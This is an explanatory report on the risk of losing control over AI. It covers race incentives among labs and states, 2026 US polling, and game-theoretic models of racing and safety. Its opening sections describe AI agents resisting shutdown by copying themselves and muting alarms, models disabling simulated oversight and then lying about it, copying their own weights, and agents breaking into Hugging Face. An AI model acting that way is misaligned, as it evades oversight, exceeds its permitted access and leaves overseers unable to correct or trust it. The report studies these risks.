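# Loss of control over AI through greed and competition: the public concern, the evidence and what governance could do

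## What people fear, and the claims that can be tested

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could beat people at every intellectual task, including the design of better machines. He called it the last invention humanity would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) traces the idea from Good to the present. Today a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are trying to build something close to Good's machine. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many people fear that these companies, seeking profit and worried about being overtaken, will release systems they cannot control, and that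 governments will step in only after something has gone badly wrong.

### What losing control would look like

In a hypothetical case, a company gives an AI agent the job of keeping its website online. An agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. This one is allowed to rent extra computers and change settings. Its training rewarded it for keeping the site online, and a shutdown counts against that. So by the time the engineers try to switch it off for repairs, it has copied itself to a rented machine and muted the alarm that would have alerted them. Nobody ordered this or profits from it. It is a minor incident if the engineers find the copy within the hour, but they have lost control if they cannot find all the copies.

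Researchers have seen some of this behaviour in laboratory tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In one study, a model copied what testers had presented as its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. Something similar happened outside a simulation in July 2026. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, OpenAI agents working on a test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, although one agent's recorded reasoning described the break-in as "outside intended scope".

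Whether that breach counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses the term whenever developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which would make the breach a short loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reserves it for cases with no clear path to regaining control. No known incident has met either of these narrower definitions.

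Severe loss of control requires a system that can undermine human control, a tendency for it to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. People choose the setting when they decide whether an agent can reach the internet, spend money or run code on a power company's computers, and commercial pressure directly affects those decisions.

People could also lose control without any AI system misbehaving. In passive loss of control, they hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, partly because their competitors do, until the decisions are too many or too opaque for anyone to check. This is the scenario most closely tied to competition, and there is little evidence on it. Uuk and colleagues leave it out of their review and look only at systems that actively resist oversight.

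Deliberate misuse is a different danger from loss of control. *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, Goldstein's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, separates malevolent people who use AI to make pathogens or cyberweapons from systems that deceive their makers and escape their control. A misused system does what its user wants, while an escaped one does something that nobody responsible for it wants, so keeping dangerous people away from a model does not prevent loss of control. The two dangers can overlap, since someone could release a system on purpose so that it escapes, and the Singapore document therefore includes both accidental and intentional scenarios.

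Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that would make it possible for AI systems to do this on a scale that matters, among them strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They asked whether each study measured what it set out to measure, covered the whole property and would carry over to real use. They graded the evidence "weakly plausible" overall, which is a judgement of its quality and not a probability. Six of the eight properties received that grade. Autonomous replication was graded "speculative" because the two available studies had conflicting results. No study scored high on carrying over to real use. Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, so it would be hard to attribute the modest grade to a wish to play down the danger. But the models in those studies date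 from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grade is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The reviewers also judged it "weakly implausible" that models have situational awareness, which includes recognising when they are being tested. That rating already looks doubtful, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models as now regularly recognising tests.

### Three motives that "greed" runs together

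Even a company with no competitors loses revenue during extra months of safety testing, and it bears that whole loss itself. Most of the benefit, a lower chance of disaster, goes to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. In an invented example, a delay costs the company $100 million and lowers by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would do $50 billion of damage. The delay is worth $500 million to society. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. If this one is worth $5 billion, the delay is worth at most $50 million to its shareholders, which is less than it costs them, so the company releases the model on schedule.

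Economists call it a market failure when a company profits from a risk but others bear the harm. The word "greed" best fits the motive to profit this way. Courts could in principle make the company pay for the harm, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it unclear whether existing liability law can do this for AI, because harm is hard to trace to one design choice and developers, app builders and users share responsibility. In the worst scenarios, no lawsuit could recover the loss.

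Competition gives AI developers a reason to move faster than they would alone, even when their owners care about the public, because being first or ahead is worth so much. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one, and because the less careful system is released anyway, the delay improves safety less than it seems to. Part of the risk from each developer's speed falls on its rivals and the public, and no single company can remove this shared risk by slowing down. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, says in the Noema interview *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* that investors would fire a chief executive who refused to release anything until the control problem was solved, and nothing would improve. He also recounts that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have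 both said they want to stop, but only if everyone else does. If they are sincere, "greed" is the wrong word for what drives them. Companies that buy AI face the same pressure, and may give an agent wider permissions than they think wise because a competitor already has.

States also compete over AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a US government commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first, and President Donald Trump's proclamation that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government could in principle correct both commercial motives by regulating. But once it sees AI as a contest with another power, it starts to see regulation as a handicap and may press its own companies to hurry. Rendall and colleagues fear a race to the bottom on safety practices and the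 rules that govern them.

It is less certain that both countries are racing. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, on Pearls and Irritations, the economist Kenneth Rogoff instead sees an arms race that neither country will slow. He also doubts the value of winning it. If China can copy or steal each American breakthrough, as he thinks it repeatedly has, the United States takes the risks of rushing for only a temporary lead.

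### Who is worried, and who suspects the worriers

Some of the loudest warnings come from the people building AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that "no one fully understands the consequences" of what AI is becoming. In the same week Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that checking whether models pursue the goals their developers intended was getting really hard (both quoted by Axios). Outside the companies, Russell told the news agency AFP that governments which let private firms "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" were guilty of a total dereliction of duty (Fortune, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, compares humanity to the owner of a very cute tiger cub.

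In March 2023, thousands of scientists and technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on the most advanced models, arguing that the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race". In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy evaluate loss-of-control scenarios. Much of the public is also uneasy, according to polls.

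Some researchers argue that AI systems will never gain the abilities needed to escape human control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people, by hypothesis, cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were real even when they were hard to conceive of, before modern medicine. That seems right, but it gives no reason to think the danger is likely.

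Others question the motives behind warnings about AI. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* recounts Altman's accusation about Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic presented as exceptionally good at getting past cybersecurity defences. Such marketing would work by suggesting that a product too dangerous to sell freely must be very powerful.

A more serious charge is regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes its industry's rules to its own advantage. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in an essay that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) links the essay to the attack that followed. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture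 strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A month later Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a worried senator on X, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." Fortune (2025) reported that he was referring to Anthropic's warning about an AI-powered cyberattack and saw it as an attempt to get legislators to restrict open-source models, which anyone may download and run.

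Sacks, by then out of office, repeated the charge in August 2026, and this time Amodei answered at length (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Amodei said that the rules Anthropic favours either exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget or apply only to cutting-edge models. This answers the complaint about start-ups fairly well, but it works less well for a rich newcomer that has just reached the frontier, or for the maker of an open model, who cannot recall it if a regulator later reverses its release. Kahn counters Sacks by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food-safety law. That is a fair point, but restaurants don't need data centres, and frontier AI is concentrated even without regulation.

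Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. Altman competes with Anthropic, Sacks invests in technology companies, and LeCun's employer had built its AI strategy around open models. Russell and Hinton sell no frontier models, so the charge of regulatory capture does not explain their warnings. The charge also doesn't settle whether the danger is real, since a warning can be both profitable and true. Those who make it accept that commercial interest shapes what AI companies do and say about safety, and people who fear a reckless race start from the same premise.

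### Three claims and what would test them

The concern breaks into three claims, each of which could be false while the others hold.

The first claim is that incentives lead developers to take more risk than they would otherwise accept. Supporting it requires cases where people judge a risk too high and take it anyway because of money or a rival. A developer might instead release a risky model because its leaders think the danger is small, in which case the cause is their beliefs rather than competition. Russell told NDTV that leading chief executives privately say "I wish I could stop". That would fit the claim, but his account is second-hand and mostly anonymous, and a wish that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence. Better evidence would be a developer that cuts testing or drops a promise when a competitor moves ahead, or experiments in which the same people choose more danger once they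 have an opponent. Evidence against the claim would include developers that hold back profitable models while rivals press on, or proof that customers pay enough for safety to make caution the winning strategy.

The second claim is that governments will act only after a warning event, meaning an incident, discovery or demonstration that makes a larger danger clear without itself being a global catastrophe. One chief executive told Russell that a Chernobyl-scale disaster was the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Amodei gives a milder version from experience in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that most policymakers were hard to convince until Mythos made the risks "undeniable".

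Taken literally, the claim is already false. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that make developers disclose their safety procedures, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess. A narrower claim, about rules that can delay or block a model, may still be true. It can be tested against past technologies by counting how often binding rules came before the first disaster and how often a disaster produced no rules. The second count matters as much as the first, because a disaster might be necessary for binding rules but not sufficient. AI also poses two difficulties of its own. Passive loss of control would involve no sudden event for a parliament to react to, and severe active loss of control might leave nobody able to legislate afterwards. Waiting for proof is therefore risky, but so is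 acting early, because rules based on thin evidence can be useless or harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma".

The third claim is that some measure would change the incentives, and this too has to be considered separately for each motive. Making a company pay for the harm it causes would work on a monopolist, but it would do less about a race whose winner expects to be rich enough to pay, or whose loser expects to be bankrupt. A common cap on the speed or scale of development would remove the disadvantage of being careful, though only among the companies it covers. Amodei's proposal falls between these two and follows the example of aviation. It would require outside testing of the largest models for four dangers, including loss of control, and give the government power to block a release. Such a measure works if developers test longer, or delay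 more, than they did without it and than their unregulated rivals do. It fails if they produce paperwork but release models just as soon, or move to a country with looser rules. Sacks's objection that a testing agency would create queues and "handicap the U.S. relative to China" can also be tested. It would gain support if Chinese developers closed the gap while American models waited for approval, and lose support if the gap held or China adopted comparable rules.

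## What surveys show about public concern

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and a larger majority want their government to keep it under human control. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In that poll, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% thought the pace about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Only about half gave that much importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, President Trump's stated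 reason for opposing a slowdown.

Respondents can't see how a developer tests its models, so their fears are poor evidence of how dangerous the race is. Polls are more relevant to the claim that governments will act only after a disaster, because politicians would have a reason to act earlier if enough voters cared about AI when they voted.

### The pace of development

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) has almost the same figure from seven months earlier. On 17–23 February, Pew asked 5,119 adults whether AI "is advancing" too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and 63% chose "too quickly". The two polls are hard to compare, so they don't establish whether the events of the summer changed opinion. Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% took it, while the three answers in the AP-NORC poll account for 99% of its respondents. Among people who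 picked a pace, 75% chose "too quickly" in February and 65% chose "too fast" in September. This ten-point drop may not reflect a real fall in concern, because people with no real opinion may choose "about right" when they have to pick an answer.

YouGov, which pays people who sign up to its panel, ran two polls in May that asked about the pace of AI development. In the first, on 9–11 May, 71% said it was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026). Three weeks later, 65% answered a similar question by saying AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). The answers add up to 100% in the first poll but 88% in the second. As a share of that 88%, the later figure is 74%, slightly higher than the earlier one. The six-point drop was therefore probably due to the answer options rather than a change in opinion.

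| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September, from Ortutay and Sanders | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

Even if Pew and AP-NORC had used identical wording, the difference between their results could reflect anything from a fall of about two points to a rise of about four, because of sampling error. The safe conclusion is that about two-thirds of Americans thought AI was moving too fast throughout 2026.

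Other question wordings move the number further. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a poll with only two choices, in which 77% preferred slow and careful development, even if that delayed breakthroughs, and 23% preferred speed, accepting that there would be mistakes. At the low end, Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026), written for the news site Semafor, reports a September 2026 poll in which half of the 1,502 registered voters called the pace too fast.

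More Americans want to slow AI development than to stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, offered four views of what American AI companies should do. The most popular, at 47%, was that they should slow down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

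### How many people fear the worst

The share of Americans who fear that AI could end humanity ranges from a fifth to three-quarters, depending on the question. In September, 73% told the Quinnipiac University Poll they were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. In another poll that month, about two-thirds saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

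Surveys find much lower numbers when they ask what will probably happen. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In the same week, YouGov asked people about a claim by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that an artificial superintelligence will kill all of humanity, no matter who builds it. 22% agreed and 50% disagreed.

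These results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can be very concerned about it and still reject Yudkowsky's claim. A real change in opinion between June and September could explain some of the gap, but the difference between "could potentially" and "will" is large enough to explain most of it. Quoting the 73% as the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe is a misreading.

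YouGov did not tell respondents that the claims were Yudkowsky's, so their opinion of him could not affect their answers. But the poll doesn't show whether hearing such a warning changes anyone's mind. To test this, a pollster would have to show the warning to a random half of the sample and then ask both halves the same questions.

It is also unclear how much of the concern is about loss of control. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Most Americans in CBS News' September poll did worry that models would act on their own to harm people. But when Pew Research Center asked respondents in February for the first type of AI that came to mind, the most common answer was chatbots, at 29%, while 8% mentioned robots and science fiction and fewer than one in 200 mentioned AI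 agents. Many of the people who told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly were probably thinking of something like ChatGPT.

More people worry about jobs than about extinction. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

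### Motives and trust

In a survey for CBS News (2026), YouGov asked 2,064 adults on 13–15 May whether AI companies and developers might be trying to encourage AI's use for each of four purposes. A majority said yes to each: giving the companies and developers more power (78%), replacing human workers (78%), making scientific and medical advances (71%) and making tasks easier (68%). Since 78% and 71% add up to 149%, at least 49% of respondents must have said yes to both power and science. About half the public therefore sees both a selfish aim and a useful one in the same companies, a more complicated view than "greed". The question did not mention profit, and a list of yes-or-no items makes it easy to agree with everything.

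The advocacy group Demand Progress came closest to asking whether companies put safety before profit. Its *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports that only 12% of 2,257 likely voters surveyed on 24–25 November 2025 trusted the technology companies developing AI "to adequately prioritize safety", while 70% distrusted them. Distrust stood at 78% among Democrats and 58% among Republicans. An advocacy group has an interest in such a result, but pollsters without that interest have found much the same. In September the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Pew Research Center found that 59% had not too much or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024. None of these questions shows whether people think the companies are reckless for money or simply not competent enough.

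The government did slightly worse than the companies in the same Pew survey, with 67% having little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither, according to Labow.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from the University of Pennsylvania, found in June and July that 68% of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while only 8% thought it had done too much. Earlier in the year, 52% of its respondents wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% preferred the states, while a third were unsure. In the poll that Gold describes, voters of both parties agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI.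 That statement is easy to agree with because it doesn't specify who would act for the public.

This distrust may help explain why independent standards are so popular. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. "Independent" suggests a body that neither the companies nor politicians run, and standards set by Congress might well have drawn less support.

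### Before and after July 2026

The polls can naturally be divided into those taken before and after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. As Our World in Data points out, long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, and only a few questions can be compared before and after that month.

The cleanest comparison shows no rise in concern. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September it was 53%. The large increase came earlier, with a rise of 11 points in the year up to March. But a question about daily life is a poor measure of fear of escaped AI agents, because people could come to see AI as a much greater danger to humanity without expecting it to affect their own daily lives.

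YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which describes a poll of 18–21 September, found more movement on risk itself. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry had also grown in Britain by then, so American party politics cannot be the whole cause. Neither rise can be attributed to the breach alone. The British survey followed a week of warnings about the risks of AI, and Quinnipiac introduced its September results by citing recent warnings about rogue agents. Warnings from AI executives on the news could have alarmed people who had never heard of Hugging Face.

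The Annenberg survey could eventually give a better answer than the comparisons above if it asks the same people again, because 1,241 people took part in both of its 2026 waves. The share who thought the government had done too little on AI went from 65% in February and March to 68% in June and July, a change within the margin of error. But the second wave ended on 19 July, too early to measure much of a reaction to that month's events.

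In Pew Research Center's longest trend on AI, the largest rise in concern followed the spread of ChatGPT rather than an accident. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, and 52% by August 2023. It then hardly changed, and was 52% again in June 2026.

My interpretation is subjective, but the evidence is consistent with a public that was already uneasy before July and became somewhat more afraid of catastrophe afterwards.

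### Party and age

That increase in fear has been mostly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats between late 2024 and August 2026, and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Overall confidence barely changed, so the overall figure alone would not have shown these shifts.

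The partisan gap over AI's pace also seems to have widened. In the two YouGov polls in May, Democrats were nine and then five points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was moving too fast. In the AP-NORC poll in September, the gap was 22 points (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). These polls came from different pollsters, but the change matches the trend YouGov found among liberals and conservatives. One plausible reason is that a Republican president opposes a slowdown. Republicans are also far more likely to believe that government policy will make sure AI is used appropriately (52%, against 20% of Democrats, in a CBS News poll).

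Most Republicans still support regulation, however. Rutgers found that 57% of them wanted AI strictly regulated, compared with 62% of Democrats. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, the share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little rose from 53% to 58%. The parties divide more sharply over working with other countries. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May and found 51% for coordination on AI and 49% for acting independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently.

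Polls differ on which age group is more concerned about AI. In early May, YouGov found that 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, against 64% of those under 30. Ortutay and Sanders report that in September, people under 30 were the more concerned group. Young adults may have changed their minds, and Gallup (2026) found that they had cooled towards AI more than others this year. The conflicting results could also come from differences between the samples.

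### Concern and votes

Few voters put AI near the top of their list of issues. In the poll that Gold reports, it came last of 13. A new organisation founded by Alex Bores sponsored the poll. The result is easier to believe because Bores, whom the AI industry had made a top target when he ran for Congress in New York, would presumably have preferred AI to rank higher.

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely named AI, hardly more than among voters in general. On these numbers, believing that AI will probably kill everyone has almost no effect on whether a voter treats it as a priority.

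Jain's title attributes this to not caring. Some respondents may have answered a strange question casually or had a distant future in mind, but others may feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who brought up the film *Terminator*, told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Even a very frightened voter has little reason to choose a candidate because of AI if he feels helpless and trusts neither party on the issue.

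AI may still affect how people vote through the issue of local data centres. Between the two Annenberg waves, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%, a much larger change than in views on regulation, and it rose among both Republicans and Democrats. Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres also became prominent in major races before the November midterm elections. A politician can respond to this concern by opposing a building project without taking a position on how developers should test their models.

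Polls are weakest at measuring what people would give up for safety. Quinnipiac's question about independent standards mentions slower AI development as a drawback, but 77% of respondents in the same poll wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway, so for most of them this is no sacrifice. If pollsters asked whether people would accept higher prices, smaller pensions or a Chinese lead in exchange for stricter testing, support would probably fall well below 86%.

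## What economic models say about racing and safety

Economists use games to study races. A game is a simplified situation in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. In a hypothetical game, two AI labs compete for a market worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one is fast, it gets 80 and the careful lab gets 20. Each fast lab adds ten percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would leave both labs with nothing.

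Two careful labs get 50 each. A lab that goes fast against a careful rival has a 90% chance of collecting 80, so it expects 72, while the rival expects 18. If both go fast, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and each expects 40. A lab therefore does better by going fast whether it thinks its rival will be careful (72 against 50) or go fast (40 against 18). In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both labs go fast and expect 40 each, although they would get 50 each if both were careful.

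| Market split and added risk per fast lab | Both careful | Fast against careful | Careful against fast | Both fast | What the labs do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20, 10 points | 50 | 72 | 18 | 40 | Both go fast |
| 80/20, 35 points | 50 | 52 | 13 | 15 | Both go fast |
| 55/45, 10 points | 50 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 40 | Both are careful |

Both labs still go fast when each adds a much larger risk of 35 points, although the chance of catastrophe is then 70% and each expects only 15. They stop racing if a lone fast lab would take a small enough share of the market. Going fast is a lab's better choice whenever the risk that each fast lab adds is below 1 − 1/(2w), where w is that share. The threshold is 37.5 points with an 80/20 split and about nine points with a 55/45 split.

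The labs in this game bear some of the losses from the risk they create. When moving fast adds ten points of risk, a lab that does so alone takes 30 in market share from its rival. The added risk reduces the two labs' combined payoff by 10. The fast lab bears 8 of that, so it still gains 22. Neither lab's payoff includes losses to the public.

The game simplifies a lot by assuming that the labs know the exact risk, choose only once and can't react to each other, and that a catastrophe is no worse for them than bankruptcy. Economists have relaxed some of these assumptions, with conflicting results.

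### Two early models

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a formal model of an AI race in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety lowers its score, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level, and a disaster leaves every firm with a payoff of zero. Each firm therefore lowers its safety level to improve its chances of winning, which pushes its rivals to do the same. A parameter called enmity measures how bad a firm considers a rival's victory relative to a disaster. A firm with little enmity would much rather lose the race than see a disaster, so it has a reason to stay careful.

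*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) added the length of the race as a factor. Players get a small benefit in each round and a large prize for finishing. Unsafe players move s times as fast as safe ones but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains. Players copy the most successful strategies. In a short race, where the prize dominates, the players as a group do better with safe development if p > 1 − 1/s, but they settle on it only if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

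If cutting corners makes a player 50% faster, those thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between them, the players race even though they would all gain from being safe. Han and colleagues find that regulation helps only in this range. Below 33%, the players do best by taking the risk, so a safety rule makes them worse off. That conclusion is based only on the players' welfare, so it is weak guidance for a danger that extends to everyone else.

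### How much of the haste comes from competition

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI labs. The model covers the period between an AI system that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A higher share gets a lab through the period sooner but leaves less time for safety research to accumulate. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three own.

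A lab will accept another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. If a common limit sets one speed for all the labs to maximise their joint profits, "enough" is r, the rate at which they discount later income. For a lab racing against others, it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, π is the part of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. N multiplies r because each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. The rest is the shared hazard, which falls on its rivals.

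Gan sets the discount rate at 0.25% a month and the prize at half the industry's value, and assumes that a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Three racing labs would then accept a month of delay only if it removed at least 8.3% of hazard, a cumulative measure that differs slightly from percentage points of probability. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of that 8.3, the shared hazard for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Labs under a common limit would accept the same delay for 0.25%. Racing labs would get through the period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common limit.

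The chance of catastrophe over the whole period depends on which of the two competitive forces is at work:

| | Speed helps win the prize | Speed does not affect the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab counts a third of the danger it adds | 75% | 12% |
| Each lab counts all of the danger it adds | 33% | 6% |

Removing the contest alone cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the full drop from 75% to the 6% reached under the common limit. If the labs already count all the danger they add, removing the contest cuts the risk from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of that full drop. Both shares are equally correct. They depend on which force is removed first, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger finds any reward for speed three times as tempting, so the two forces multiply. Gan averages over both orders and attributes 65% of the drop to removing the contest.

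These results depend heavily on the inputs. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are its judgements, not measurements. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to make the model produce that figure. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if labs race this hard and believe the danger is that high, but it can't show that they race this hard.

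Labs may not believe the risk is that high. When Gan lowers the catastrophe probability at full speed to 25%, the contest's average share of the explanation falls to 44% and the shared hazard explains more. Below about 11.8%, the contest explains nothing, because impatience and the shared hazard are enough to make labs spend half their computing power on research. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10%. Those surveys didn't ask about a full-speed race, for which a higher figure makes sense, but 11.8% is already close to their range. In this model, an observer could not tell whether labs were rushing because of rivalry or optimism.

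In the model, delay also reduces danger only because safety researchers learn something in the meantime. If they learned nothing, slower development would just mean more months of living with dangerous systems, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or under a common limit.

One lab can't do much alone. If it slows to the speed of the common limit while its two rivals respond as they like, the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit achieves when it binds all three labs.

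### Whether more competitors make it worse

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

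A firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only below a critical market size, but firms above that size race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago, where two of the three economists work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each has room to pursue both speed and safety.

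A year earlier, one of those three economists had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), the worst case is two rivals, and adding more makes each of them more careful. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Loosening restrictions makes its system stronger relative to the others and so raises its chance of winning, but the least restricted system determines the danger for everyone. With more players, a slightly stronger system is less likely to decide who wins, so each has less reason to loosen restrictions. When the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, the temptation to do so is roughly proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. That is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten.

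Gan's calculations mostly support the later paper. The risk is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. But these figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, so each lab feels responsible for a smaller share as more join. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the competitive pressure on each one peaks at three labs, although total risk still rises from one lab to five, the range Gan computed.

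The claim that more competitors mean more danger is plausible, but it depends on whether firms divide a fixed pool of resources and whether an extra lab adds danger of its own. A merger policy based on that claim would need better evidence than these models provide.

### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

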